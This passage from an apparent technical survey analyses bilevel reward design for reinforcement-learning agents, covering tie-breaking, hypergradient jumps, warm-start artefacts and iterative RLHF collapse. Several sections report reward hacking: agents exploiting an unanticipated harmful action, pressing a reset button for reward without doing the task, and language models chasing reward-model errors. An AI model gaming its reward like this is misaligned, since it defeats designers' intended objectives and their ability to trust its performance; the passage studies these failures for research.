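Without an entropy bonus, two policies can give the agent exactly the same return but give the designer very different losses. The hyper-objective F(x) then depends on which policy the agent adopts. The designer's own optimization leads to such ties, because the smallest reward penalty that changes the agent's behavior is the one that leaves the agent indifferent between the two policies.

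### Optimistic and pessimistic solutions

Let S(x) be the set of best responses under r_x. The designer can resolve ties in two standard ways:

- The optimistic version minimizes F_opt(x), the lowest value of f(x, π) over all π in S(x). It assumes that the agent breaks ties in the designer's favor.
- The pessimistic version minimizes F_pes(x), the highest value of f(x, π) over the same set. It assumes that the agent breaks ties against the designer.

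The KKT and value-function reformulations both solve the optimistic version, because the designer's optimizer picks the policy as well as the reward.

In the two-action example with τ = 0, the versions differ at a single point.

| Reward penalty x | Best responses | F_opt(x) | F_pes(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | p = 1 | 1.098 | 1.098 |
| 1 | any p from 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
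| 1.01 | p = 0 | 0.102 | 0.102 |
| 1.1 | p = 0 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

The optimistic solution is x = 1, with a cost of 0.1. The pessimistic problem has no solution. Its cost approaches 0.1 as x falls toward 1 but jumps to 1.1 at x = 1, so for every penalty above 1 there is a slightly better one. Salas gives an example with the same pattern, in which a leader minimizes |x| + y and the follower's choice of y switches from 0 to 1 as x passes zero.

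This difference between the versions is general. By Berge's maximum theorem, which Salas proves, a limit of best responses in a finite decision process whose rewards vary continuously with x is always a best response to the limiting reward. At a jump, F_opt therefore takes the lower of the nearby values, so it has a minimum over any closed and bounded range of x. F_pes takes the higher value and may have no minimum.

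### What a margin costs

The practical solution is to set the penalty slightly above the level that makes the agent indifferent. With a penalty of 1 + m, the agent receives m less by choosing B, and the designer's loss is 0.1(1 + m)², about 0.2m above the optimistic value. If the agent optimizes perfectly, any positive margin m is enough, and a smaller margin gives the designer a lower loss.

Real agents need a larger margin m, because training may leave them up to δ short of their best return. An agent with that shortfall can choose B with probability δ/m, so the designer's cost can be as high as δ/m + 0.1(1 + m)². With δ = 0.01, this worst-case cost is 1.10 for a margin of 0.01, 0.31 for 0.05, 0.19 for 0.2 and 0.25 for 0.5. The best margin is about 0.2, which is twenty times δ.

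A margin also protects against errors in the designer's model of the agent's reward, but less so in long tasks. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) restates the standard bound that if no reward changes by more than e, no optimal Q-value changes by more than e/(1 − γ). An action whose Q-value exceeds every alternative by g is therefore certain to stay optimal only if e is below g(1 − γ)/2. For a single decision with g = 0.05, the designer can misjudge each reward by up to 0.025. With the same g and γ = 0.99, this limit falls to 0.00025, although most errors will do less damage than the worst case.

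*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an exact method for finding rewards with such a margin. The designer has a fixed budget of bonuses to place on states and wants the agent to reach certain target states. A mixed-integer linear program finds an "optimal interior-point allocation" of the bonuses, which keeps its value however the agent breaks ties and tolerates small errors in the assumed rewards and several kinds of imperfect decision-making. In the paper's tests, which included defending a network against cyberattacks, this allocation was more robust than the standard optimistic solution in every case, without much extra computation.

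Such an allocation exists if the designer can reach the optimistic optimum without spending the whole budget. In the two-action example, if the penalty may not exceed 1, the optimistic solution is still x = 1 with a cost of 0.1, but it uses the whole budget and leaves no room for a margin. A designer who must plan for unfavorable ties can then do no better than x = 0, with a cost of 1.

Wu, Ma and colleagues also show that the designer cannot always make the best response unique. For instance, no bonus on states can separate two actions with identical effects. A margin therefore has to separate the policies the designer wants from those it does not, but need not break harmless ties.

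### Descending toward a cliff

With τ = 0, the derivative of F in the example is 0.2x everywhere except at x = 1, where it is undefined. A designer who starts at x = 1.5 and follows the exact hypergradient lowers the penalty toward 1, and the cost falls from 0.225 to about 0.1. The next step crosses x = 1, the agent switches to B, and the cost jumps to about 1.1. The designer still goes on lowering the penalty until x = 0, because the gradient, though correct at every step, remains positive and contains no information about the jump.

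Chen, Xu and Zhang (2023), in *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization*, prove when this can happen. They use the Hausdorff distance between solution sets, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set. If S(x) is nonempty, closed and bounded for every x, then F_opt is continuous for every continuous f exactly when S(x) changes continuously in this distance. In the example, S(x) contains only p = 1 when x is just below 1, but every p when x = 1. The distance between these two sets is 1 however close the two penalties are.

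The agent's response can jump even when the inner problem is convex. The agent's linear program is convex, but it has flat directions at every tie, which strong convexity would rule out. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) notes the same danger for convex inner problems in general and develops descent methods that rely on extra curvature near the relevant inner solutions.

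Xu proves that the map from rewards to optimal policies can jump when actions tie for best, even though the optimal Q-values change smoothly, and applies this result to language models. Many chains of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer, so a reward for correctness alone leaves them tied. A small extra reward, such as a penalty for length, can then change which chains are optimal. Xu interprets several published training failures as such jumps and offers perturbation experiments with multiple rewards as evidence. However, a sharp change in a trained model's behavior could also come from the training dynamics rather than from a jump in the exact optimum.

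### Hard problems with a smooth F

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which F is smooth and the inner solution is unique, but a large class of algorithms makes no progress. The inner variable is a chain of q numbers. The inner objective penalizes the gap between the first number and 1/√q and the gaps between neighboring numbers, so at the solution all of them equal 1/√q. The designer's objective depends on x and on the second half of the chain, and the hyper-objective is F(x) = (x + 1)²/2.

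The algorithm starts with x and every number in the chain at zero, and each inner gradient step can make at most one more number nonzero. With T outer steps of K inner steps each, the second half of a chain of 2TK numbers never moves. The designer's estimated gradient stays at zero, although the true slope at x = 0 is 1. The result covers algorithms that change a number only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it, including the standard implicit, unrolled and penalty methods.

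The theorem is about general optimization, and its hard case depends on inner problems that become flatter as the chain grows. A finite decision process with an entropy bonus avoids this obstacle, because exact soft Bellman updates converge at a rate that does not depend on the number of states. A neural network trained by policy gradients has no such guarantee, and a task whose only reward lies at the end of a long corridor may cause a similar difficulty.

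*Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* (2026) starts from this hardness result and studies inner problems between the convex and the strongly convex case.

### Conditions under which the gradient has a meaning

Chen and colleagues get positive results from the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which allows many solutions, but imposing it on the inner problem alone is not enough. In their counterexample, the inner objective is y₂²/2 and the designer's is x·y₁, with y₁ and y₂ both between 0 and 1. For every x, the inner solutions are y₂ = 0 with any y₁. The designer prefers y₁ = 1 when x is negative and y₁ = 0 when x is positive, so F_opt(x) is the smaller of x and 0, which has a kink at x = 0.

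They therefore assume, following earlier work, that the condition also holds for the inner objective plus any sufficiently small multiple of f. Gaur and colleagues made the corresponding assumption about V − f/λ for large λ. With this assumption and standard smoothness conditions, F has a Lipschitz gradient. A penalty method that compares two inner solutions then finds a nearly stationary point almost as fast as gradient descent would on an ordinary smooth problem.

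*Select-then-differentiate* (Masiha, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact account of the kinks when the inner problem's solutions form a connected surface, as the minima of large networks often do. F_opt is differentiable if, for every x in a neighborhood, the surface contains a single best solution for the designer, even though the inner problem has infinitely many solutions. The hypergradient is then the implicit formula with the inverse Hessian replaced by a pseudoinverse, which ignores the flat directions along the surface. When two solutions are equally good for the designer, a small change in x can switch which one is better and produce a kink.

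Masiha and colleagues' algorithm samples N approximate inner solutions, keeps the one that scores best for the designer, and differentiates there. The bound on the squared selection error includes a term that falls only as N^(−1/k), where k is the dimension of the surface. With k = 10, halving this term takes about a thousand times as many samples. They tested a simplified version on choosing training data for language models, and it scored highest on mathematics benchmarks among the methods compared.

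This kind of selection suits a reward designer who will deploy the selected policy, because the designer can train several agents on the same reward and keep the best. That makes the optimistic assumption partly true. If somebody else will train an agent on the finished reward, nobody makes that selection, and F_opt is too favorable.

Policy optimization meets the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for some agents but not others. In the two-action example with τ = 0 and x below 1, the squared gradient with respect to θ, divided by the shortfall, is (1 − x)p²(1 − p). This goes to zero as p approaches its optimum of 1, so no positive constant satisfies the condition. With an entropy bonus, the condition holds if the action probabilities stay bounded away from zero, but the constant can be tiny. In a finite decision process with the bonus, F is smooth whether or not the condition holds, because the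 best policy is unique and varies smoothly with the reward.

For neural policies, the convergence proofs assume the conditions they need without showing that they hold. The proof for AHO assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition and an invertible Hessian at the selected best response. The invertible Hessian isolates that best response, so the algorithm can follow it as x changes slightly. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* describes this second assumption as much weaker than requiring a unique best response. But if the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition holds for all parameter vectors, gradient ascent with very small steps carries every starting point continuously to some best response. The best responses then form one connected set, so an isolated best response must be the only one.

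Isolation also fails in networks with rectified linear units, because rescaling the weights can leave the policy unchanged. This failure is harmless, since F can still be smooth. It is more useful to ask whether the agent's behavior is isolated, but these proofs do not establish that for deep networks.

### How training picks a solution

An actual training run does not select the policy that is best or worst for the designer. *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* (Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues, 2022) compares two common procedures. A cold start trains the inner model from the same initial parameters after every change to x, while a warm start continues from the parameters reached in training for the previous x.

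Cold-starting and warm-starting the inner problem give the same result if it is strongly convex and every run converges. They differ when it has many solutions. For a convex quadratic inner problem, gradient descent ends at the solution nearest to its starting point, which is the initial parameters for a cold start and the previous solution for a warm start. The warm-start result therefore depends on the whole sequence of outer parameters x. If that sequence keeps cycling through a few values of x, the inner parameters converge to a point that solves the inner problem for all of those values, if such a point exists.

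Vicol and colleagues demonstrated this memory with dataset distillation, where x is a small artificial training set and the designer wants a model trained on it to do well on real data. In one test, the real data formed two concentric rings and x contained only two points, one for each class. During a warm-started search, the two points traced the boundary between the rings. The network retained what it had learned from their earlier positions and classified the real data almost as well as a network trained directly on that data. New networks trained on only the final two points, or on any single pair from earlier in the search, did badly.

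They repeated the comparison on image datasets with ten classes, where guessing gives about 10 percent accuracy. They also tested a learned data-augmentation network, which alters the training images, and tuned it on validation data.

| Accuracy (percent) | MNIST, 1 artificial image | MNIST, 10 artificial images | CIFAR-10, 10 artificial images | MNIST, learned augmentation | CIFAR-10, learned augmentation |
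|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 30.7 | 89.1 | 46.9 | 84.9 | 45.4 |
| Warm start | 90.8 | 97.5 | 59.8 | 92.8 | 59.3 |
| Warm start, then retraining from scratch | 12.9 | 17.1 | 8.9 | 9.2 | 11.1 |

The warm start had the highest accuracy during the search in every column, but its final outer parameters were nearly useless for training a new model. The cold-start accuracies are lower, but a new model can reach them. Warm starts do not always fail this way. Vicol and colleagues cite a 2016 study that used a warm start to tune regularization strengths and noise levels, and models retrained from scratch did better than the original ones.

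When many values of x are equally good, the approximation of the hypergradient also affects which one is found. In another experiment, Vicol and colleagues adjusted 13 artificial data points so that a regression model trained on them would fit one real point. Every length of Neumann series led to a valid solution, but longer series, which also account for the flat directions of the inner problem, gave solutions with smaller values. Many rewards induce the same behavior, so a similar effect is likely in reward design. As in the earlier example with eleven choices, a short series would favor reward parameters that act on decisions where the agent is still undecided.

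### A reward that works only along its training path

Most of the reward-design methods described so far continue training from the previous policy, because restarting would take a full training run for every change to the reward. This can go wrong in the two-action example. Suppose we train a softmax agent with τ = 0 at x = 2 until its score difference is θ = −10, so that it almost never chooses B, and then lower the penalty by 0.1 after every 1,000 policy-gradient updates with step size 1.

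After 20 reductions the penalty is zero, but θ is still about −10, because the softmax gradient almost vanishes there, as shown earlier. The designer records a cost near zero and concludes that the agent needs no penalty. A new agent that starts at p = 0.5 chooses B 95 percent of the time after about 25 updates on the same reward, and the designer's cost approaches 1.

In this example, enough further training would reveal the mistake because the old policy is no longer a best response. More training never reveals it if the old policy is still exactly optimal under the new reward, which can happen even in simple decision processes. Wu, Ma and colleagues point out that visit frequencies don't determine the policy in states the agent never reaches. A warm-started agent may have learned sensible behavior in those states from an earlier reward, while a new agent trained on the final reward may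 act arbitrarily there. The difference matters if the agent later starts from such a state.

The evidence for this concern varies in strength. Vicol and colleagues prove only for restricted inner problems that cold starts converge and are equivalent to fully converged warm starts. The retraining failures they report come from supervised learning experiments. The worked example supports the inference that a learned reward can fail in the same way, but those experiments do not.

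The retraining tests by Hu and colleagues and by Sevriukov and colleagues, described earlier, are more encouraging because the learned rewards transferred to new agents on small tasks. But these tests did not compare warm-started and cold-started searches for the same reward, so they cannot measure how much a warm start loses.

With a cold start, the agent's response no longer depends on earlier rewards, but it still depends on the length of training. *Test like you Train in Implicit Deep Learning* (Ramzi, Ablin and colleagues, 2023) studies outer parameters tuned for exactly N inner updates. It proves that, if the inner problem is affine, the outer loss is quadratic and the outer parameters are flexible enough, running more than N updates afterwards cannot lower the outer loss, because the tuning has already made the result after N updates as good as possible. In the experiments, networks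 defined by a fixed-point equation showed this effect, but meta-learning, in which one set of outer parameters must serve many tasks, often benefited from extra updates.

A designer who only wants the policy can keep the warm-started one and evaluate it on new data, because the search may have leaked information about the designer's objective into it. If the reward will be reused, the designer should train several new agents on it, with different random seeds and the training length planned for deployment. The worst of their scores is a better guide than the score from the search, and it approximates the pessimistic objective over the policies that training actually finds.

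## Rewards fitted to a weak or incomplete learner

Training several new agents with the search's own algorithm guards against an unlucky seed, but all of them can miss the same behavior. The designer learns how agents react to a reward from inner training runs, and those runs may overlook a policy that would earn the agent more. The argument that this leads to bad rewards has four steps:

1. The designer sees only the policy that the inner loop found.
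2. The search adjusts the reward until that policy scores well.
3. A stronger learner, or one that starts from a different policy, finds a policy with a higher return under the same reward.
4. The new policy does worse on the designer's objective.

The last step does not follow from the others, because a stronger learner may also serve the designer better. The argument therefore shows only that a tuned reward can fail, and experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

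### A third action

Suppose the two-action example also has an action C, which is as harmful as B. It gives the agent a reward of 1.5, which the penalty x does not affect. The designer now minimizes the probability that the agent chooses B or C, plus 0.1x². The agent keeps its entropy bonus with τ = 1 and has one score per action. Each inner run starts with probability 0.001 on C and the rest divided equally between A and B, as it might if the agent first learned by imitating people who almost never choose C.

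Twenty policy-gradient updates with step size 1 settle the choice between A and B but raise the probability of C only to about 0.0012 because, as before, a softmax policy's gradient is tiny for actions the agent rarely takes. The designer in effect solves the old two-action problem, keeps x ≈ 1.23 and believes that harm occurs 44 percent of the time. The true best response to this penalty is to choose A 29 percent of the time, B 23 percent and C 48 percent, so harm occurs 71 percent of the time.

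| Reward penalty x | Harm after 20 updates | Cost the designer expects | Harm at the best response | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| 0.45 | 0.635 | 0.655 | 0.772 | 0.792 |
| 1.23 | 0.443 | 0.595 | 0.710 | 0.861 |

The penalty of 1.23 looks best to the designer but is worse than no penalty. At 1.23, 62 percent of the probability that a further increase takes from B goes to C, and only 38 percent goes to A. A designer who knew the true response would choose a penalty of about 0.45.

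The training run looks normal. After 20 updates, the agent's return is growing by only about 0.0001 per update. C passes 10 percent after roughly 120 updates and then climbs to nearly 48 percent within the next 30 updates.

Unrolling all twenty updates gives a more accurate derivative but leads to the same penalty. Giving the designer a second parameter, a reward penalty on C, does not help either. Raising that penalty from zero reduces harm at a rate equal to the probability of A times the probability of C. That rate is 0.14 at the best response but 0.0007 at the policy the designer sees. If the second penalty has the same quadratic cost as the first, the search sets it to about 0.0035.

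### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

Tuning a reward to a particular learner can be very useful. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) found that the reward for an agent with limited abilities often should not equal the designer's objective. In their first experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in a grid with three dead-end corridors, and the designer's objective was the number of worms it ate. The bird planned a fixed number of steps ahead, but reaching food could take eight steps. Its reward combined eating with a bonus for actions it had not taken recently in its current state.

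At intermediate planning depths, the bonus made the bird search systematically. In some cases, the bird with the bonus did at least as well as one that planned two steps further and was rewarded only for eating. At depths of eight or more, the designer's objective was the best reward.

In a second experiment the bird could plan without limit but could not see worms from a distance. Rewarded only for eating, it ate 0.0000086 worms per step, far fewer than a bird that moved at random (0.0060). The best reward raised this to 0.0745, about two thirds of the rate that a bird could achieve if it remembered where it had looked.

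Gupta and colleagues prove that a learned reward can also cancel a flaw in the learning algorithm. Popular policy-gradient methods omit a factor of γᵗ that should give later decisions less weight, so their updates are not the gradient of any objective. With a suitable reward and discount factor, the flawed update becomes the correct one for the task reward. For a given policy, one suitable choice is to set the agent's discount factor to zero and reward each action with its Q-value, scaled by how early the policy tends to visit the state.

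This correction can mislead a learner that doesn't have the flaw. For example, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and then ends, with γ = 0.99, the corrected reward for each action is its Q-value, ignoring scaling. An agent that cares only about its next reward picks the action with the highest Q-value and walks to the goal. An agent that adds up future rewards does better by stepping back and forth beside the goal, because each step gives about 0.98, while entering the goal gives 1 only once.

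The rewards for the bird carry a similar risk. In the second experiment, the best weights were 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus for neglected actions. A bird that could see every worm and maximized this reward would have little reason to hurry to the food. Sorg and colleagues optimized the reward separately for each agent, so they did not test how a reward fitted to one agent would work for another.

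One experiment moved rewards between two environments while keeping the agent the same. In one environment, the agent could not tell two dark cells apart, and in the other, a fan blew it away from the food. The agent's model of the world was wrong in both, and with the best rewards it learned to avoid the places it could not predict. In the environment with the fan, the agent averaged 0.078 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark cells, 0.081 with the reward tuned for the fan, and 0.034 with the designer's objective. A reward that compensates for a limitation seems to carry over as long as the new situation involves the same limitation.

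### How often tuned rewards fail

Booth and colleagues call a reward overfitted if it beats some alternative in the setting where the designer tuned it but loses to that alternative across a wider range of settings. They tested 5,196 rewards for a Q-learning agent in a version of the food-and-water grid of Singh and colleagues. The ranking of the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at 0.8, with a correlation of 0.07 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). When they changed the learning rate instead, the correlation was 0.11. For 107 rewards written by experts, the correlations between rankings under different learning algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

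In the accompanying user study, 15 of 22 experts submitted a reward that did clearly worse, under at least one of three standard algorithms, than another reward they had tried.

These scores add up performance over the whole of training, so a reward that leads to slow learning ranks low even if the final policy is right. The study, which used a single environment, is good evidence that the best reward depends on the learner, but weaker evidence about whether a stronger learner will find a harmful policy.

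*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) addresses that question by making agents more capable under a fixed, imperfect reward. Larger models earned more of the imperfect reward and less of the true one. With longer training, both rewards rose at first, but then the true reward fell. Agents that could choose their actions more precisely earned about the same imperfect reward but less true reward. Some of the declines were sudden, so results from weaker agents would have given little warning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same pattern in language models, where high scores indicate real quality early in training but no longer do once optimization reaches unfamiliar outputs.

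McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, point out that the rewards in the 2022 experiments were hand-made to illustrate the problem, and study rewards learned from comparisons instead. They freeze the learned reward, train a new agent on it from scratch and score that agent on the true reward. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, they varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps with the same number of comparisons. More training improved the original agent but made the new agents worse.

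This result complicates the argument because a better-trained inner agent led to a less reusable reward. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the well-trained agent supplied almost only examples of good running, so the reward model had little information about a beginner's clumsy behavior. If so, a designer needs comparisons from every stage of training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses human preferences to correct a faulty reward, then trains new policies on the corrected reward. Policies trained with new random seeds were still nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps, which is possible only if the designer controls the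 later training.

*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) reports more favorable results. Its learned reward networks did not seem to overfit to the agent's hyperparameters, and they could also train types of agent that were not used to learn the reward. Some of the networks sped up learning on small tasks such as CartPole and improved final performance on HalfCheetah, even for these new types of agent.

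Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, tested one reward for both transfer and exploitation. The search covered twelve numbers that determine how much an agent in a grid world earns for seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or operating a door or box. It took 1,560 training runs, split between an evolutionary method and random search. On a task the search had never used, the evolved reward beat both the task reward alone and a novelty bonus. However, only 4 of 20 agents trained with the evolved reward solved that task, compared with all 20 trained with a reward whose events were hand-written for it.

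The evolutionary search's scores were too optimistic, as all three of its finalists scored 0.10 to 0.18 lower on new seeds. Metoyer attributes this to selecting the luckiest candidates, but selection alone does not explain why the three random-search finalists, which were also the best of 120, all scored higher on new seeds.

Metoyer then added a free action that reset the agent's internal "needs" and so rewarded it without any progress on the task. On one of the tasks used in the search, the success rate averaged over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, which is lower than with no learned reward. The reset action plays the same role as C, which was available during the search but missed by the learner. However, the reset action did not exist during the search, so a stronger inner learner could not have found it.

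In a companion paper, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents with a hand-designed reward of the same kind also learned to press a reset button and stopped solving the task. Solving it would have earned them more reward, so the harmful policy was a failure of learning, and a learner that fully optimized that reward would have avoided it.

### When the policy leads and the reward model follows

Iterative training from human feedback can reverse the roles. The policy produces responses, people judge them, and the reward model retrains on those judgments. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, therefore treat the policy as the leader and the reward model as the follower. Let φ be the parameters of the reward model and φ*(θ) the parameters that best fit judgments of the policy's own responses. The policy maximizes J(θ, φ), its average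 score from the reward model minus a charge for moving away from a reference policy. The total derivative again has two parts:

∂J/∂θ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∂J/∂φ.

Standard training follows only the first term. The second, which they call the steering term, accounts for how current responses change the future reward model. It corresponds to the gradient term that Chakraborty and colleagues restored in PARL, with the leader and follower roles swapped.

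With the implicit function theorem, Gauthier and colleagues show that following the full derivative amounts to ordinary policy-gradient training on a corrected reward,

r_φ(y) + g · I(y).

Here I(y), the influence of response y, is the change in the fitted parameters φ* when y gets slightly more weight in the training data. The vector g is the average gradient of the reward model's score with respect to φ. If the reward model overrates y, training on y tends to lower the policy's future scores, so the correction is usually negative, while for underrated responses it is usually positive.

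Anticipating how the reward model will be retrained can lead a policy to improve its true rating rather than manipulate the model. Suppose the reward model fits numerical ratings by least squares and includes a freely adjustable constant. After retraining, its average error on the policy's responses is zero, so the average score equals the average true rating. A policy that anticipates the retraining therefore maximizes the true rating, minus the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. This reasoning depends on accurate ratings and does not apply to pairwise comparisons, where the constant cancels out.

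Without the steering term, the policy moves toward whatever the current reward model overrates. Retraining on the resulting responses can reinforce the error, or correct it only after the policy has moved on to a new one. Gauthier and colleagues call this alignment collapse. For an idealized linear reward model, they prove that the policy moves only along the direction given by the first reward model, however many rounds of retraining follow, and ends up past the best point on that line.

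Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back. The exact term requires the inverse Hessian of the reward model's loss, so they replace that matrix with the identity and use only each response's own gradient. For numerical ratings, the correction is then a chosen weight times

−[r_φ(y) − U(y)] · ‖∇_φ r_φ(y)‖²,

where U(y) is the true rating. This "relaxed" version requires knowing U while the policy trains. A "lookahead" version estimates the error from how much the score of y changed in the reward model's latest update. If the score has just fallen, the model had probably overrated y.

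They first tested the relaxed version on problems with known answers. In one, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions and the true rating peaked at a single target. The reward model had two layers of 32 units, and training lasted 4,000 rounds. Standard training approached the target and then drifted away, while FPO ended close to it, with similar results across five seeds.

Two simpler changes also helped standard training. Using a reward model with 256-unit layers largely eliminated the collapse, and so did keeping all earlier training data instead of only the latest 50 samples. A buffer of 500 samples did not help consistently. In this experiment, the collapse thus came largely from a follower that had too little capacity and was trained on too little earlier data.

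The language-model test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and trained only the last layer of the reward model. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight short answers to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest score, with or without the correction. A frozen copy of the same Llama model supplied the preferences in place of people. The trained policies then answered the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, and another model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

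| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

General knowledge was unaffected, with all three policies scoring about 49 percent on the MMLU benchmark. The comparison in the first row favors the relaxed version, because it queries the source of the preferences when it selects an answer and standard training does not. The lookahead version has no such advantage. Its margin is small, and if the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favorable would occur about 3 percent of the time. All training runs used the same random seed.

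The stand-in for human judgment scored each answer by its probability under the frozen Llama model, which was also the policy's starting point. Part of the gain may therefore come from keeping the policy close to that model. A comparison with the untrained model would help settle this, but none of the three comparisons includes it.

The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, so that each policy has exactly one best-fitting reward model. Gauthier and colleagues checked this in the ten-dimensional experiment and found that the Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 points they examined. The corrections with and without the inverse Hessian still pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956. This supports omitting the inverse Hessian to save computation, but it doesn't show that either correction matches the reward model's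 actual response, because the formula with the inverse Hessian relies on strong convexity, which didn't hold.

### Checks before using a reward

The test that McKinney and colleagues use is to retrain from scratch. In the three-action example, this finds C if the new agents start with equal probabilities on all three actions, because twenty updates then bring them within a percentage point of the true best response. If the new agents again start with probability 0.001 on C, they repeat the original mistake, no matter how many seeds the designer tries.

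It is therefore worth training at least one agent with a stronger optimizer than the search used. Exact mirror-descent updates with τ = η = 1 bring C to within a percentage point of its final 48 percent in eight steps, even when C starts at 0.001. In larger tasks the designer can vary model size, training length, and the precision of actions and observations, all of which mattered in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. If no tested agent exploits the reward, that result applies only to learners no stronger than those tested and to shortcuts that exist in the test environment.

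Stronger optimizers still depend on which actions the agent tries. With 100 sampled choices per update, the agent in the example tries C about twice in twenty updates. Forcing it to take every action at least 1 percent of the time would give about 20 trials of C, enough to show that C gives more reward than A. Random exploration is much less useful when the shortcut is a long sequence of actions. An agent choosing at random among four actions produces a particular sequence of ten about once in a million attempts.

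The designer can also measure the inner gap, V*(x) minus the return of the policy in use. In the example it is 0.64 after twenty updates at x = 1.23, which is far too large for a converged agent. Computing V* exactly requires a known and fairly small decision process. Otherwise the designer has to estimate it from the best policy that any learner has found, and the estimated gap will be close to zero if every learner missed C. Without an entropy bonus, even a policy with a small true gap can be completely different from the optimal one, as in the relaxed KKT program.

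Wu and colleagues design robust rewards that leave a margin between wanted and unwanted policies. They show how large this margin must be if the agent maximizes its return plus an entropy bonus, weighted by τ, on its visit frequencies. Let b be the difference in return between the planned policy and the best suboptimal deterministic policy. With 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.99, their bound guarantees the designer 90 percent of the planned return if τ is below about b/2,800. Calculating b requires considering every policy, so a designer who does not know about C may overestimate it.

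All of these checks use the designer's own objective to evaluate the agent, so none of them can show that the objective is wrong. Suppose f includes only B as a harm. At x = 1.23, a fully trained agent has an inner gap of zero, and B occurs 23 percent of the time with every restart and every stronger optimizer, but the true rate of harm is still 71 percent.

Testing the agent in changed environments can reveal some of these errors. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found learned rewards that differed substantially from the true reward yet trained policies with almost identical returns. The difference would matter only if the environment changed. Human designers make similar mistakes. In Booth and colleagues' user study, 83 percent of the experts' rewards encoded the task correctly when food and water were close together, but only 47 percent did when they were at opposite corners.

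*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The method infers which true objectives could have led to that reward and plans cautiously where those objectives differ. In the example, such an agent might avoid C because nobody considered it when choosing the penalty on B. But if none of the candidate objectives penalizes C, the agent has no reason to avoid it.
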